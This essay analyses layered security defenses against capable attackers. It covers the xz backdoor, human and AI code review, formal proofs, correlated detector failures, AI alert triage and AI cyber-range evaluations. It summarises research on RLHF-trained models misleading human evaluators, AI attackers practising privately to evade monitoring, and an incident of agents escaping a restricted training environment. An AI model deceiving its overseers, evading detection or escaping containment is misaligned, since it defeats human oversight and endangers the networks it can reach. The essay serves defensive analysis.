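A reviewer can stop a flaw without understanding it by rejecting any code that the author hasn't made plainly correct. Under this rule, a very clever author gains little from complexity. But the project also turns away good code, because some software is complicated however well people write it.

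Neither experiment tests the premise that sound parts can be flawed in combination, because each flaw sat in one short, self-contained change. Flaws that arise from combinations are hard to rule out, probably because there are so many combinations to consider. A program with 100 functions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. In most of these, the functions never affect one another, but the reviewer has to know in which ones they do.

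### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-known case of a flaw spread over several harmless-looking parts is the backdoor that Jia Tan added to XZ Utils in 2024.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins with a harmless change that Jia Tan sent to the xz project on October 29, 2021. Lasse Collin, who maintained xz as an unpaid hobby, accepted Jia Tan's first contribution in February 2022. By the end of that year, after apparently fake accounts had pressured Collin, Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval. Przymus and Durieux (2025) found in *Wolves in the Repository* that Jia Tan did most of the project's maintenance in 2023, including translations.

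Review did approve a change that the backdoor later depended on. In June 2023, someone called Hans Jansen submitted a small speed improvement, and Collin accepted it and reworked part of it himself. The change was plausible on its own, and Przymus and Durieux say it is still unclear whether it was part of the plan. Collin could have studied it for a month and found nothing wrong, because the harmful files did not arrive until eight months later.

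Jia Tan added those files directly on February 23, 2024, among test data that people seldom read. Part of the backdoor was only in the packaged release, not in the shared code that reviewers normally see. The backdoor targeted a different program, which handles remote logins and doesn't itself use XZ Utils, but some Linux distributions had connected the two indirectly for unrelated reasons. A reviewer who checked only XZ Utils or only the login program would have had little reason to suspect the combination.

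So the case supports the premise about sound parts. It is weaker evidence that careful reviewers miss malicious code, because no independent reviewer seems to have examined the malicious files before the release. A later change, made on February 28, comes closer to showing a reviewer missing a flaw. It contained a subtle typo that silently disabled a security feature, and the project's records list Collin as the person who entered the change. According to the *Timeline*, it is more likely that he missed the typo than that Jia Tan forged the record.

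Participants at a 2025 government summit concluded that organisations need to know who develops their software, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026). Requiring this would make it harder for attackers to contribute under invented identities, but it would also exclude honest volunteers who prefer to stay anonymous.

Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer who found the backdoor, was trying to reduce background activity on his machine so he could measure software performance when he noticed that login processes were using a surprising amount of processor time. He also remembered an odd error from automated tests a few weeks earlier. He published the finding on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). In a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". Schneier on Security's *XZ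 Utils Backdoor* (2024) puts the discovery weeks before the code would have entered Debian and Red Hat Linux, two major distributions.

Besides Freund's measurement, errors from a testing tool also pointed to the backdoor. They began to appear on Red Hat distributions on March 4, and Jia Tan responded with a misleading fix, then quietly corrected the real cause. With thousands of people running early versions of Linux, somebody else might have pursued one of these signs. But both signs came from the attacker's mistakes, and a more capable attacker would make fewer. One lucky discovery also can't show how many similar backdoors are still in place.

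A change unrelated to the investigation might also have ended the attack. On February 29, a programmer tidying up a central Linux component proposed removing its link to the XZ Utils library, and the project accepted the change on March 5. The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes that this would apparently have defeated the backdoor. Unlike review, the change didn't depend on anyone noticing anything wrong, so it would have worked however well Jia Tan had hidden the files.

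### Judging work that AI wrote

People don't seem to become more careful when an AI model is the author. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. Bappy and colleagues also interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them work with Gemini 2.5 Pro. No developer in the coding sessions mentioned security in their first instructions to the model, even though some had just explained the relevant risks in the interview. The study is small and the model is old, but the result resembles that of *Less is More*, where people often had the necessary knowledge but didn't use it until reminded.

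Those models weren't trying to deceive anyone. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied whether training for approval makes wrong work harder to recognise. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people are likely to approve. During training, an automatic score usually replaces the people's judgments. Wen and colleagues trained small models this way, and people judged answers from before and after the training. For questions about a long text, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

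| Task | Basis of the training score | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a text | Human judgements on this task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions about a text | General human preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

Training barely made the models more accurate. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, yet they judged those programs less accurately. The wrong programs had become harder to read, so the students relied on their tests, which the programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

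In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the software behind the study. They found that it had cut the texts so short that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The model that scored the answers never saw the text, so it could hardly reward correct ones, and the trained model had little to learn except how to sound convincing. When they fixed these problems for one of the three settings and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer raised its score at the expense of accuracy. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also incomplete. Wen replied that human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole text either.

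This is a serious objection to the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it matters less for deliberate flaws. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human part of the study, and the original evaluators did approve more of the wrong answers. An attacker could also set up this kind of flawed training on purpose. The original study can't show how reviewers with unlimited time would have done, since its evaluators had only three minutes for a long text.

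### AI reviewers

If people miss flaws because they overlook things or don't know enough, AI reviewers ought to help. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested this by asking AI models to review the security of 89 programs they had written themselves, all of which a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable. The models recognised 70 of them (79%) as vulnerable. CodeQL, a widely used conventional scanner, found none of the flaws.

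The 79% can't be compared with the rates for people, because the flaws were different. The test also used only vulnerable programs, so it didn't measure how often the models raise false alarms. A year earlier, Amro and Alalfi (2025) found in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* that one commercial AI reviewer often missed serious flaws, including SQL injection, and commented mostly on style and typing errors. Irregular's tests show that models have become much better at finding flaws since then, so that result is weak evidence about today's best reviewers.

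The attacker's greater ability matters less when the reviewer is an AI, because the defender can use an equally capable model. An AI reviewer can also examine many combinations of parts. But the attacker still chooses the flaw, and can often test it privately against the same reviewer. If a reviewer catches 79% of flawed versions and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who prepares ten versions has about a 91% chance that at least one will pass. The attacker then submits only a version that passed. Defenders can make this testing harder by using a reviewer that outsiders can't access.

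### Proof instead of judgement

A machine-checked proof could remove most of the author's advantage. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) divides the work into three steps:

1. Someone turns the user's requirement into a specification, an exact mathematical description of what the program must do.
2. Someone writes a program to meet it.
3. Someone writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and software checks the proof.

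AI can do all three. The reviewer doesn't have to understand the program or the proof, because the checker accepts only valid proofs, whoever wrote them. Unlike a test, which covers a few inputs, a proof covers every valid input, so an attacker can't hide a flaw that violates the specification in code that reviewers neglect. Proof therefore still works as a defense when attackers become more capable, at least for the properties in the specification.

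AI is also reducing the human work that such methods require. *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that write specifications for the code of operating software and other complex systems without human help. Software then searches a formal model of each system for violations. This gives weaker assurance than a proof about the code itself, but it can be used on software that had no specification. The paper describes the technique as reliable, although the agents it uses are often unreliable.

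The weak point is the specification. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list, where the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. In one of the study's collections, every specification the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification.

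Someone therefore has to judge whether the proof is about the right property. *AuXSpec* (2026) argues that this judgement becomes a more important barrier as AI gets better at writing code and proofs. Researchers are trying to reduce how much judgement is needed. In *claimcheck*, one model translates the specification back into plain English without seeing the original requirement, so it can't use the requirement to fill gaps in the specification. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) turns specifications into programs and runs them on examples, including inputs that programming contestants designed to break wrong solutions. According to *AfterVibe* (2026), running specifications this way catches errors that AI judges miss.

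A subtle gap can survive these checks too, so it matters who writes the specification. An attacker who supplies it with the code can again choose where to leave the gap, and the reviewer must again read carefully, though usually with less to read. If the defender writes the specification, the attacker has to find an existing gap. In XZ Utils, for example, a proof that the program restores compressed files exactly wouldn't have excluded the backdoor, because the compression still worked. To exclude it, the specification would also have had to forbid the library from interfering with other programs, and the proof would have had to cover the packaged release as well as the public code.

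## How layers combine

Few programs come with a machine-checked proof, so most firms rely on several imperfect layers and hope that one will stop what another misses.

### Multiplying miss rates

A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks it fails to flag. Three layers with miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30% together miss 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6% of attacks if their mistakes are independent, meaning that getting past one layer doesn't change the chance of getting past the next. This is the usual argument that several weak layers make a strong defense.

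If the layers don't fail independently, their combined miss rate is the first layer's miss rate, times the second's miss rate for attacks that passed the first, times the third's miss rate for attacks that passed both. If every attack that passes the best layer also passes the other two, the last two rates are 100%, and the three layers together miss 10% of attacks, the same as the best layer alone. The weaker layers still detect 80% and 70% of attacks, but they add no protection to the best layer and continue to raise false alarms.

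Real scanners fall between these extremes. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) tested the signature scanners of 32 antivirus products on 1,599 malware samples from 2008, checking each sample daily for up to 30 days. Among the 26 best scanners, none caught every sample every day on its own, but 25% of the possible pairs and 52% of the possible groups of three did.

But the scanners' mistakes were far from independent. At least once, 14 of the 26 scanners missed the same sample on the same day. If their mistakes had been independent, the chance of this happening anywhere in the study would have been less than 1 in 600, even if each scanner had missed 10% of samples, which is more than any of them did.

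Different programs that do the same job can share flaws, because programmers tend to make the same mistakes. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that assuming that flaws are independent overstates how much extra effort an attacker needs against a network that runs varied software.

### Practising against every layer

An able attacker with private copies of all three layers can increase the overlap deliberately by testing different versions of a program on them. If the layers' mistakes are independent, about one version in 167 passes all three, so an untested version fails 99.4% of the time. Testing lets the attacker discard the failures and send only a version that passed.

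Arriving attacks that pass the best layer also tend to pass the others, because the attacker has selected for attacks that pass every layer. This pushes the combined miss rate from 0.6% towards 10%. It can go higher, because the attacker's practice also raises the best layer's miss rate.

Using different detectors together still helps against an attacker who has practised on only one. *Statically Detecting Adversarial Malware through Randomised Chaining* (2021) reports that malware altered to fool one antivirus detector often fails against another, especially if the two rely on different features. It therefore proposes running several detectors in a chain, although this slows scans and raises more false alarms. According to the paper, however, an effective static defense is unlikely if the attacker can predict which software protects the machine. Choosing the detectors at random makes prediction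 harder, but malware that passes every detector in the pool will get through whichever ones are chosen.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested three combinations of weak defenses for machine-learning models against attackers who knew about the defenses, and concluded that combining weak defenses does not produce a strong one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, AI agents that could revise their programs got past the commercial products in 71 of 90 runs, even though those products combined several kinds of detection.

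### Repeated attempts and long attacks

Two more illustrations show how much depends on what happens after an alarm.

In the first case, a layer detects 99% of attacks, and an attacker makes 100 independent attempts. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. But failed attempts raise alarms. If the first alarm ends the campaign, the attacker succeeds only if the first attempt passes, which has a 1% chance. If defenders react only after ten alarms, the chance is about 10%. If the attacker can return under a new identity after every alarm and make all 100 attempts, the chance is 63% again.

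In the second, an intruder needs 32 steps to reach a goal and has a 95% chance of staying unseen at each. The chance of staying unseen throughout is 0.95³², or 19%. The number of steps comes from the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts, so those attempts can't show how many steps the model could have taken unseen.

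The 19% is also very sensitive to the intruder's skill. At 99% per step, the chance of staying unseen rises to 72%.

Dependence changes all three illustrations, but it doesn't always favour the same side:

| Illustration | Independent outcomes | Fully dependent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that pass three layers with miss rates of 10%, 20% and 30% | 0.6% | 10% |
| Chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes a layer that detects 99% | 63% | 1% |
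| Chance of staying unseen for 32 steps, at 95% per step | 19% | 95% |

In the second row, dependence helps the defender. Lohn (2025) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that worms and networks of hijacked computers make huge numbers of attempts, but the attempts are so alike that they typically all fail or all succeed against a given target. AI could make each attempt different. In the third row, dependence helps the intruder, because a monitoring tool that classifies the intruder as an ordinary employee at the first step may keep doing so.

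Lohn's mathematical model is more encouraging for defenders. With n layers that each fail with probability p, the chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. Ten layers that each fail 43% of the time would hold this chance to about 0.1% against five attempts. Against five million attempts, 17 more layers would keep it there. Attackers have to increase their attempts exponentially to offset a steady increase in layers. However, few firms could find 27 layers that fail independently.

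Lohn also models attackers who learn, so that once they beat a layer, they can get past it every time. Against 15 layers that each let through 5% of attempts, an attacker who doesn't learn would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. An attacker who learns would fail only about 285 times before beating the last layer, so the defender has to notice one of those failures. If each failure has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker and getting them removed, only about one attacker in two million gets through. Even with 100,000 such attackers, the chance that any of them gets through is below 5%.

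That result holds only if the failures happen where the defender can see them. If the attacker can make all 285 mistakes on a private copy, only the 15 successful steps take place on the real network. With the same 5% risk of detection at each step, 46% of attackers would get through unseen.

### The signed recipe app

Layers can work together well when they use different evidence. Unit 42's study found that its parent company's products blocked every AI-related sample that reached a customer. Unit 42 also describes Recipe Lister, an app that looked like a recipe finder but contained a backdoor. It appeared in more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts.

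The installer had a valid code signature, a cryptographic mark that identifies a program's publisher and shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed. (This is unrelated to the signatures that scanners search for.) The mark made the file look legitimate and initially suppressed static detection. The file then raised suspicion because its publisher was uncommon on the customer's computers and its contents were almost perfectly random. Finally, a sandbox ran the file, and its verdict triggered the block. Unit 42 says the program never succeeded in running on a protected machine.

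A code signature can make a file look legitimate, but it doesn't make an unfamiliar publisher common or change how a backdoor behaves in a sandbox. The publisher check also used data from the customer's own network, which an attacker testing the attack elsewhere would not have had.

The case also shows how layers can become dependent. If the other checks had relied on the code signature as much as the static one did, a single piece of false evidence would have kept them all from raising an alert. There is no sign that the makers of Recipe Lister had practised against this product, so the case provides little evidence of how the same layers would perform against an attacker who had.

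### AI that investigates alerts

Defenders can use AI to add a layer or to improve the ones they have. The best-measured use is alert triage.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario. For each alert, the model could search the surrounding records before dismissing the alert or passing it to an analyst. The researchers tried five common ways of organising this work, and in every one the model dismissed at least 40% of the 225 alerts that came from the attack.

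Searches that found nothing were a large part of the problem. With one method, the model dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30% when they returned some. An empty search may only mean that the model looked in the wrong place. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong.

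Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's private reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent needs stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. With the same model, this system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It sent analysts about 230 alerts, 218 of them real.

That gain is impressive, but the test favoured the system. The researchers designed it after studying failures on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning, so the test provides little evidence about quieter intrusions. Real attacks also made up 18% of the alerts. If they made up 1%, as in the earlier example, slightly less than half of the alerts that reached analysts would be real.

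The five original methods also tended to miss the same attacks. The best one alone caught 134 of the 225 attack alerts, and at least one of the five caught 199, so combining them could have helped a lot. But all five missed the other 26, and if their mistakes had been independent, they would all have missed at most about 9. All five used the same model, so a firm that wants a second AI reviewer would probably do better to choose a different one.

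High overall accuracy can hide missed attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 34 of the 35 alerts in one set correctly (97%), but its one mistake was missing one of the set's five real attacks.

AI can also respond to an attack, with mixed results so far. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) set AI defenders against AI attackers. One defender detected an intruder after 32 minutes and contained the attack after 48. Another lost its early advantage by failing to replace credentials, leaving default monitoring settings in place, and locking itself out. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), human operators avoided false alerts better than any of the automated agents.

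### When analysts see the AI's answer

AI triage usually works alongside people, so its value depends on whether they catch its mistakes. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails that staff report as suspicious. The trial randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to work with or without the tool. Those who used it found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of work, or 3.1 times as many under more pessimistic assumptions about the emails and the tool's accuracy. Most of the gain came from not having to review emails the tool had judged harmless.

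The tool made no mistakes on the emails in the trial, so Bono changed some of its verdicts to see how analysts would react. When a changed verdict labeled a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw the verdict missed the email 46% of the time. Analysts without the tool missed the same kind of email 17% of the time.

Suppose the tool mistakenly clears 20% of malicious emails and the firm blocks the rest. If analysts check the cleared emails without seeing the tool's verdicts, the combined miss rate is 3.4%. If they see the verdicts, it is 9.2%. If nobody checks, all 20% get through.

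Bono argues that having analysts check emails the tool has cleared brings little benefit, and Microsoft's product closes these emails without review. But even analysts who saw the wrong verdict caught more than half of the malicious emails. Their review could help a lot if an attacker has practised against the tool, though they would have to read many harmless emails to find the few malicious ones. Hiding the tool's verdict until analysts have made their own decision should preserve more of the benefit.

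Vendors report gains too. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts using one company's AI tool completed simulated investigations 45 to 61% faster and with 22 to 29% higher accuracy.

### AI that reads malware and repairs flaws

There is less evidence on AI malware analysis. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a VirusTotal tool that examines the code of every add-on published for the AI agent OpenClaw, so that the marketplace can approve, block or attach a warning to each one. Google gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Anthropic found Mythos Preview extremely capable at reconstructing plausible source code from a compiled program. An analyst could use the same skill on disguised malware, but Anthropic used it to look for flaws in legitimate software.

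Finding and repairing flaws has an advantage over recognizing attacks, because no attacker can use a flaw once it is repaired. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to look for faulty settings in a test version of their own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes Aardvark, a tool that scans software for flaws and proposes fixes, and says the tool had already found new flaws in open-source programs. Google has similar tools, Big Sleep for finding flaws and CodeMender for fixing them. Neither company reports how often the proposed fixes are correct.

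A fix protects users only once they install it, and until then attackers can study it, as exploit_agent does. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for them succeeded. Firms that install fixes slowly may therefore be worse off as AI speeds up repair, even if everyone else is safer.

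### Practice against private knowledge

The attacker's main advantage is that they can practise out of sight. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers experimenting with AI agents and deliberately vulnerable test systems, apparently to make AI-written attacks more reliable before using them. The attacker also chooses the time and the target, and needs only one route to work.

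Defenders have information that a practice system, such as a copy of an antivirus product, lacks. This includes a firm's records of who normally logs in where and which publishers' software its staff use. Elastic, which sells security software, reports that its AI triage system raised its share of correct verdicts from 60% to 92% without a change of model. The improvement came from giving the AI the company's investigation guides, staff data and the reasons analysts had closed similar cases in the previous 30 days. The figures are Elastic's own and don't show how many attacks the system missed, but they suggest that private context can matter as much as a better model.

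This advantage shrinks once an intruder is inside and can read some of the same records. Defenders can protect it by storing security logs and detection rules where ordinary accounts can't reach them.

Defenders also control the system under attack. Lohn notes that they can slow risky processes by requiring a person's approval, limiting file transfer speeds or locking accounts after failed logins. In the model, a single attack's chance of success stays the same if both sides speed up equally, but it changes a lot with a small change in their relative speed. Slowing the attacker can therefore compensate for detection that is hard to speed up. When defenders catch an attacker, they can also change the stolen password or fix the flaw, which stops anyone else who was relying on it.

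AI strengthens both sides' advantages, so it doesn't automatically restore the balance. If a firm buys a standard AI detector and leaves it on the default settings, attackers can easily practise against it. Practice helps them less if the firm connects the detector to its own records and acts quickly on alarms.

### Detection alongside hard barriers

Capability-robust measures reduce how much a firm has to recognise in the first place. Login keys and call-back checks do this for impersonation, and three other measures do it for intrusions more generally. Isolation removes connections between systems. Memory-safe programming languages prevent a program from reading or overwriting memory that it shouldn't, a common source of serious flaws. Least privilege means giving each account only the access that its work requires. All three leave gaps:

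| Measure | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Routes between systems | Connections that people need, and flaws in the software that enforces the separation |
| Memory-safe code | Most memory errors | Logic errors, and code where programmers have switched the protection off |
| Least privilege | Access that an account doesn't need | Misuse of the access that it does need |

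In Anthropic's work on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, the model Mythos Preview found many memory flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine. Even after several thousand scans, it could not turn any of these into a working attack because of Linux's layered protections. But it did find ways for someone with an ordinary account on a machine to take full control, in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. One protection places the kernel's data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who can alter memory needs a second flaw to find out where to do it. Such barriers raise the number of flaws an attacker needs, but a model that is good at finding flaws can sometimes find all the flaws it needs.

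Memory-safe code would remove many of the flaws in this example, but not the logic errors that Mythos Preview also found, some of which let strangers log in as administrators.

The first reason to keep detection is that barriers can fail without anyone noticing. AISI's staff found faulty settings on their own platform only when they went looking for them, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a restricted training environment through a flaw in an internal service. Monitoring gives the firm a chance to notice such failures. OpenAI describes its own defenses as combining monitoring with access controls, hardened systems and limits on outgoing traffic.

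Barriers also make detection more effective. If an intruder can reach the customer records in 10 steps, with a 95% chance of staying unseen at each, the theft goes unnoticed 60% of the time. If isolation and least privilege lengthen the route to 32 steps, the figure falls to 19%.

Combining detection with barriers can also limit the damage when one of them weakens. Imagine 100 intruders who have each taken over a different account and want a particular set of data. With no restrictions on access, a detector that catches 70% of thefts lets 30 succeed. If attackers improve until it catches only 30%, 70 succeed. Now suppose least privilege prevents 80 of the accounts from reaching the data. Of the remaining 20 thefts, 6 succeed when the detector catches 70%, and 14 succeed when it catches 30%. Most of the protection now comes from the access rules, but even the weakened detector stops 6 thefts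 that the rules would have allowed.

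## The capability levels at which each layer weakens

The detector in the last example went from catching 70% of thefts to 30% as attackers improved. Few published tests measure how a real detection layer performs against successive AI models. The nearest equivalent is a set of short tasks that Irregular gives to OpenAI's models. Some of these tasks require the model to avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools.

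### Irregular's evasion scores

The set has 22 tasks, each with a single goal. They cover network attack (network mapping, firewalls and file servers, for example), finding and exploiting flaws, and evasion. When Irregular wrote about GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, it gave no percentages. It said that the model sometimes identified the right approach and then failed to act on it. Two later reports give average success rates:

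| Skill | GPT-5.5 (first report) | GPT-5.6 Sol (first report) | GPT-5.6 Sol (second report) | GPT-6 Astra (second report) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack | 100% | 98% | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 92% | 91% | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 54% | 56% | 51% | 52% |

Sol's scores differ between the reports, perhaps because the tasks or test conditions changed, so models can be compared fairly only within one report. Evasion rose by 2 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol and by 1 point from Sol to Astra. Neither rise means much, because Sol's evasion score differs by 5 points between the reports.

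The averages also hide how uneven Astra's results are. Irregular reports that Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. Its average in the other two areas was perfect, so both unsolved tasks must be evasion tasks. If, say, seven of the 22 tasks test evasion, Astra's average on the other five was about 73%. In other words, it did well on some evasion tasks and failed others every time, which is different from having an even chance on each. (In the first report, GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 at least once, but the tasks may have changed since.)

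An attacker can easily make repeated attempts against a private copy of the monitoring tool. If Astra solves a task 73% of the time, two attempts give it a 93% chance of at least one success. More attempts may not help on a task it never solves.

### Stealth and exploitation

The scores suggest, but don't establish, that models are getting better at breaking in and no better at going unnoticed. The gap between 100% and 52% isn't enough to show this, because Irregular may have set harder evasion tasks. The trends are better evidence, but they clearly diverge only between Sol and Astra, since none of the three scores moved much from GPT-5.5 to Sol. If there are seven evasion tasks, one task going from never solved to always solved changes the average by 14 points, so the set is too small to reveal moderate progress.

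Irregular also found that Sol had clear limitations in operational security, the habits that keep an attacker from being noticed or traced. Sol did worse on tasks that required quick decisions, which an intruder on a monitored network often has to make. Google found noisy agents in real attacks, which is consistent with these limitations.

The claim that "stealth lags" probably holds for long intrusions but not for single files. In Yuan and colleagues' *BypassGym*, much weaker models usually got a program past commercial security products. Keeping a whole intrusion quiet is a broader skill, because it takes many correct choices in a row, often with no sign of which one went wrong.

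One plausible reason that stealth lags behind exploitation is that a successful exploit is easier to check. If a command runs that shouldn't, the exploit worked, so a company can train and test a model on thousands of such problems. Stealth is harder to check because it depends on the monitoring tools and on who reads the alerts. If this is the reason, the lag could shrink quickly once someone trains a model against realistic monitoring.

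The threat can also grow while the score stays flat. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, quotes Irregular's estimate that a successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, at the same price per token. The estimate covers all of Irregular's tests. If it also holds for the evasion tasks, an attacker could buy about three times as many successful evasions with the same money, even though the success rate has hardly changed.

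### The AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Short tasks can't show whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. Irregular tests this with a separate set of long scenarios, on which Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. The AI Security Institute builds whole simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges.

| Simulated network | What it represents | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
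| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company, with a 32-step route that the institute planted | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, and 6 of 10 for a newer version. GPT-5.5: 2 of 10, and later 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A company doing sensitive research, with stronger controls and no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol: none. GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11. GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

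Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, and that the next-best model in that test, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's first result. AISI later published improved results from a newer version of Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to rank models that finish two, three or six times, but they were enough to show that The Last Ones was becoming too easy.

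The attacker also starts with access to both of the older networks. Neither network has defenders, so a model could complete every step no matter how much detectable activity it produced.

Zero Energy is a harder test. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its design went through threat modelling (a systematic search for ways to attack it) and a security review. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both Astra models solved the network without human help in every completed run, and that they found routes the institute hadn't deliberately put there. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that both models built their own tools and formed and tested hypotheses, which the institute said it had not seen before on its ranges.

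The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. (The five hours were GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, not a typical one.)

Thesis9 sets out why the result is a little weaker than it sounds. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. The models had no passwords, but they started in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so a member of the public would get less help from the version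 on sale.

Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team, and this is the most important limit on what the results show about detection. The controls failed to stop any of the 23 completed Astra runs, which is evidence against relying on automatic prevention alone. But if they raised alerts, nobody was there to act on them. Even the quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would give an attentive security team a lot of time to respond.

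Attackers who want to avoid the AI companies' monitoring can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. In tests during 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and AISI has since measured a smaller gap. AISI cautions that the finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent gains by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

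### Simulated networks with defenders

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of AI hacking should include active defenders because models are close to solving tests without them. A few such tests exist, though none is as thorough as Zero Energy.

*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, by the security company Alias Robotics, describes AI attackers facing an automated defender that closed ports and changed rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55%, and in several military configurations the defender stopped every attack. Alias Robotics sells this kind of defense, so its account needs some caution. The success rate also varied so much between configurations that the defender can't be the only factor, and the difference may come from the network.

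Besides stealth, these tests measure whether the defender acts before the attacker finishes. A defender who detects an attack late can still stop it by closing the port in time, while an attacker who finishes first succeeds even if the defender saw everything. Closing ports on a simulated network inconveniences nobody, but in a company it may stop people working.

Speed seems to decide many of these contests. In the *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* tests, the better AI defender contained an intruder after 48 minutes, about 15% of the time GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its quickest run on Zero Energy. The networks were different, so this only roughly indicates that a good defender could have stopped that run. A worse defender, like the one that locked itself out in the same tests, would not have stopped it.

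### What the companies' thresholds measure

AI companies set capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. When a model crosses one, defenders might take that as a sign that their own layers no longer work, so it matters what the thresholds describe.

| Company | Threshold | A model reaches it if it can | Is staying undetected mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | No |
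| OpenAI | Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of whole attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | No |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale | No |
| Anthropic (2025) | None, but a capability that it undertook to watch | Greatly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Yes, as one example |

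Only Anthropic's 2025 policy mentions hard-to-detect intrusions, and it sets no formal threshold for them. A model can meet either of OpenAI's Critical conditions without demonstrating stealth, although an attack on a hardened target may well require it in practice.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach Critical, in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both GPT-6.2 models also meet the Critical threshold.

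OpenAI's own tests of Astra concentrate on exploitation and on working out how compiled programs function:

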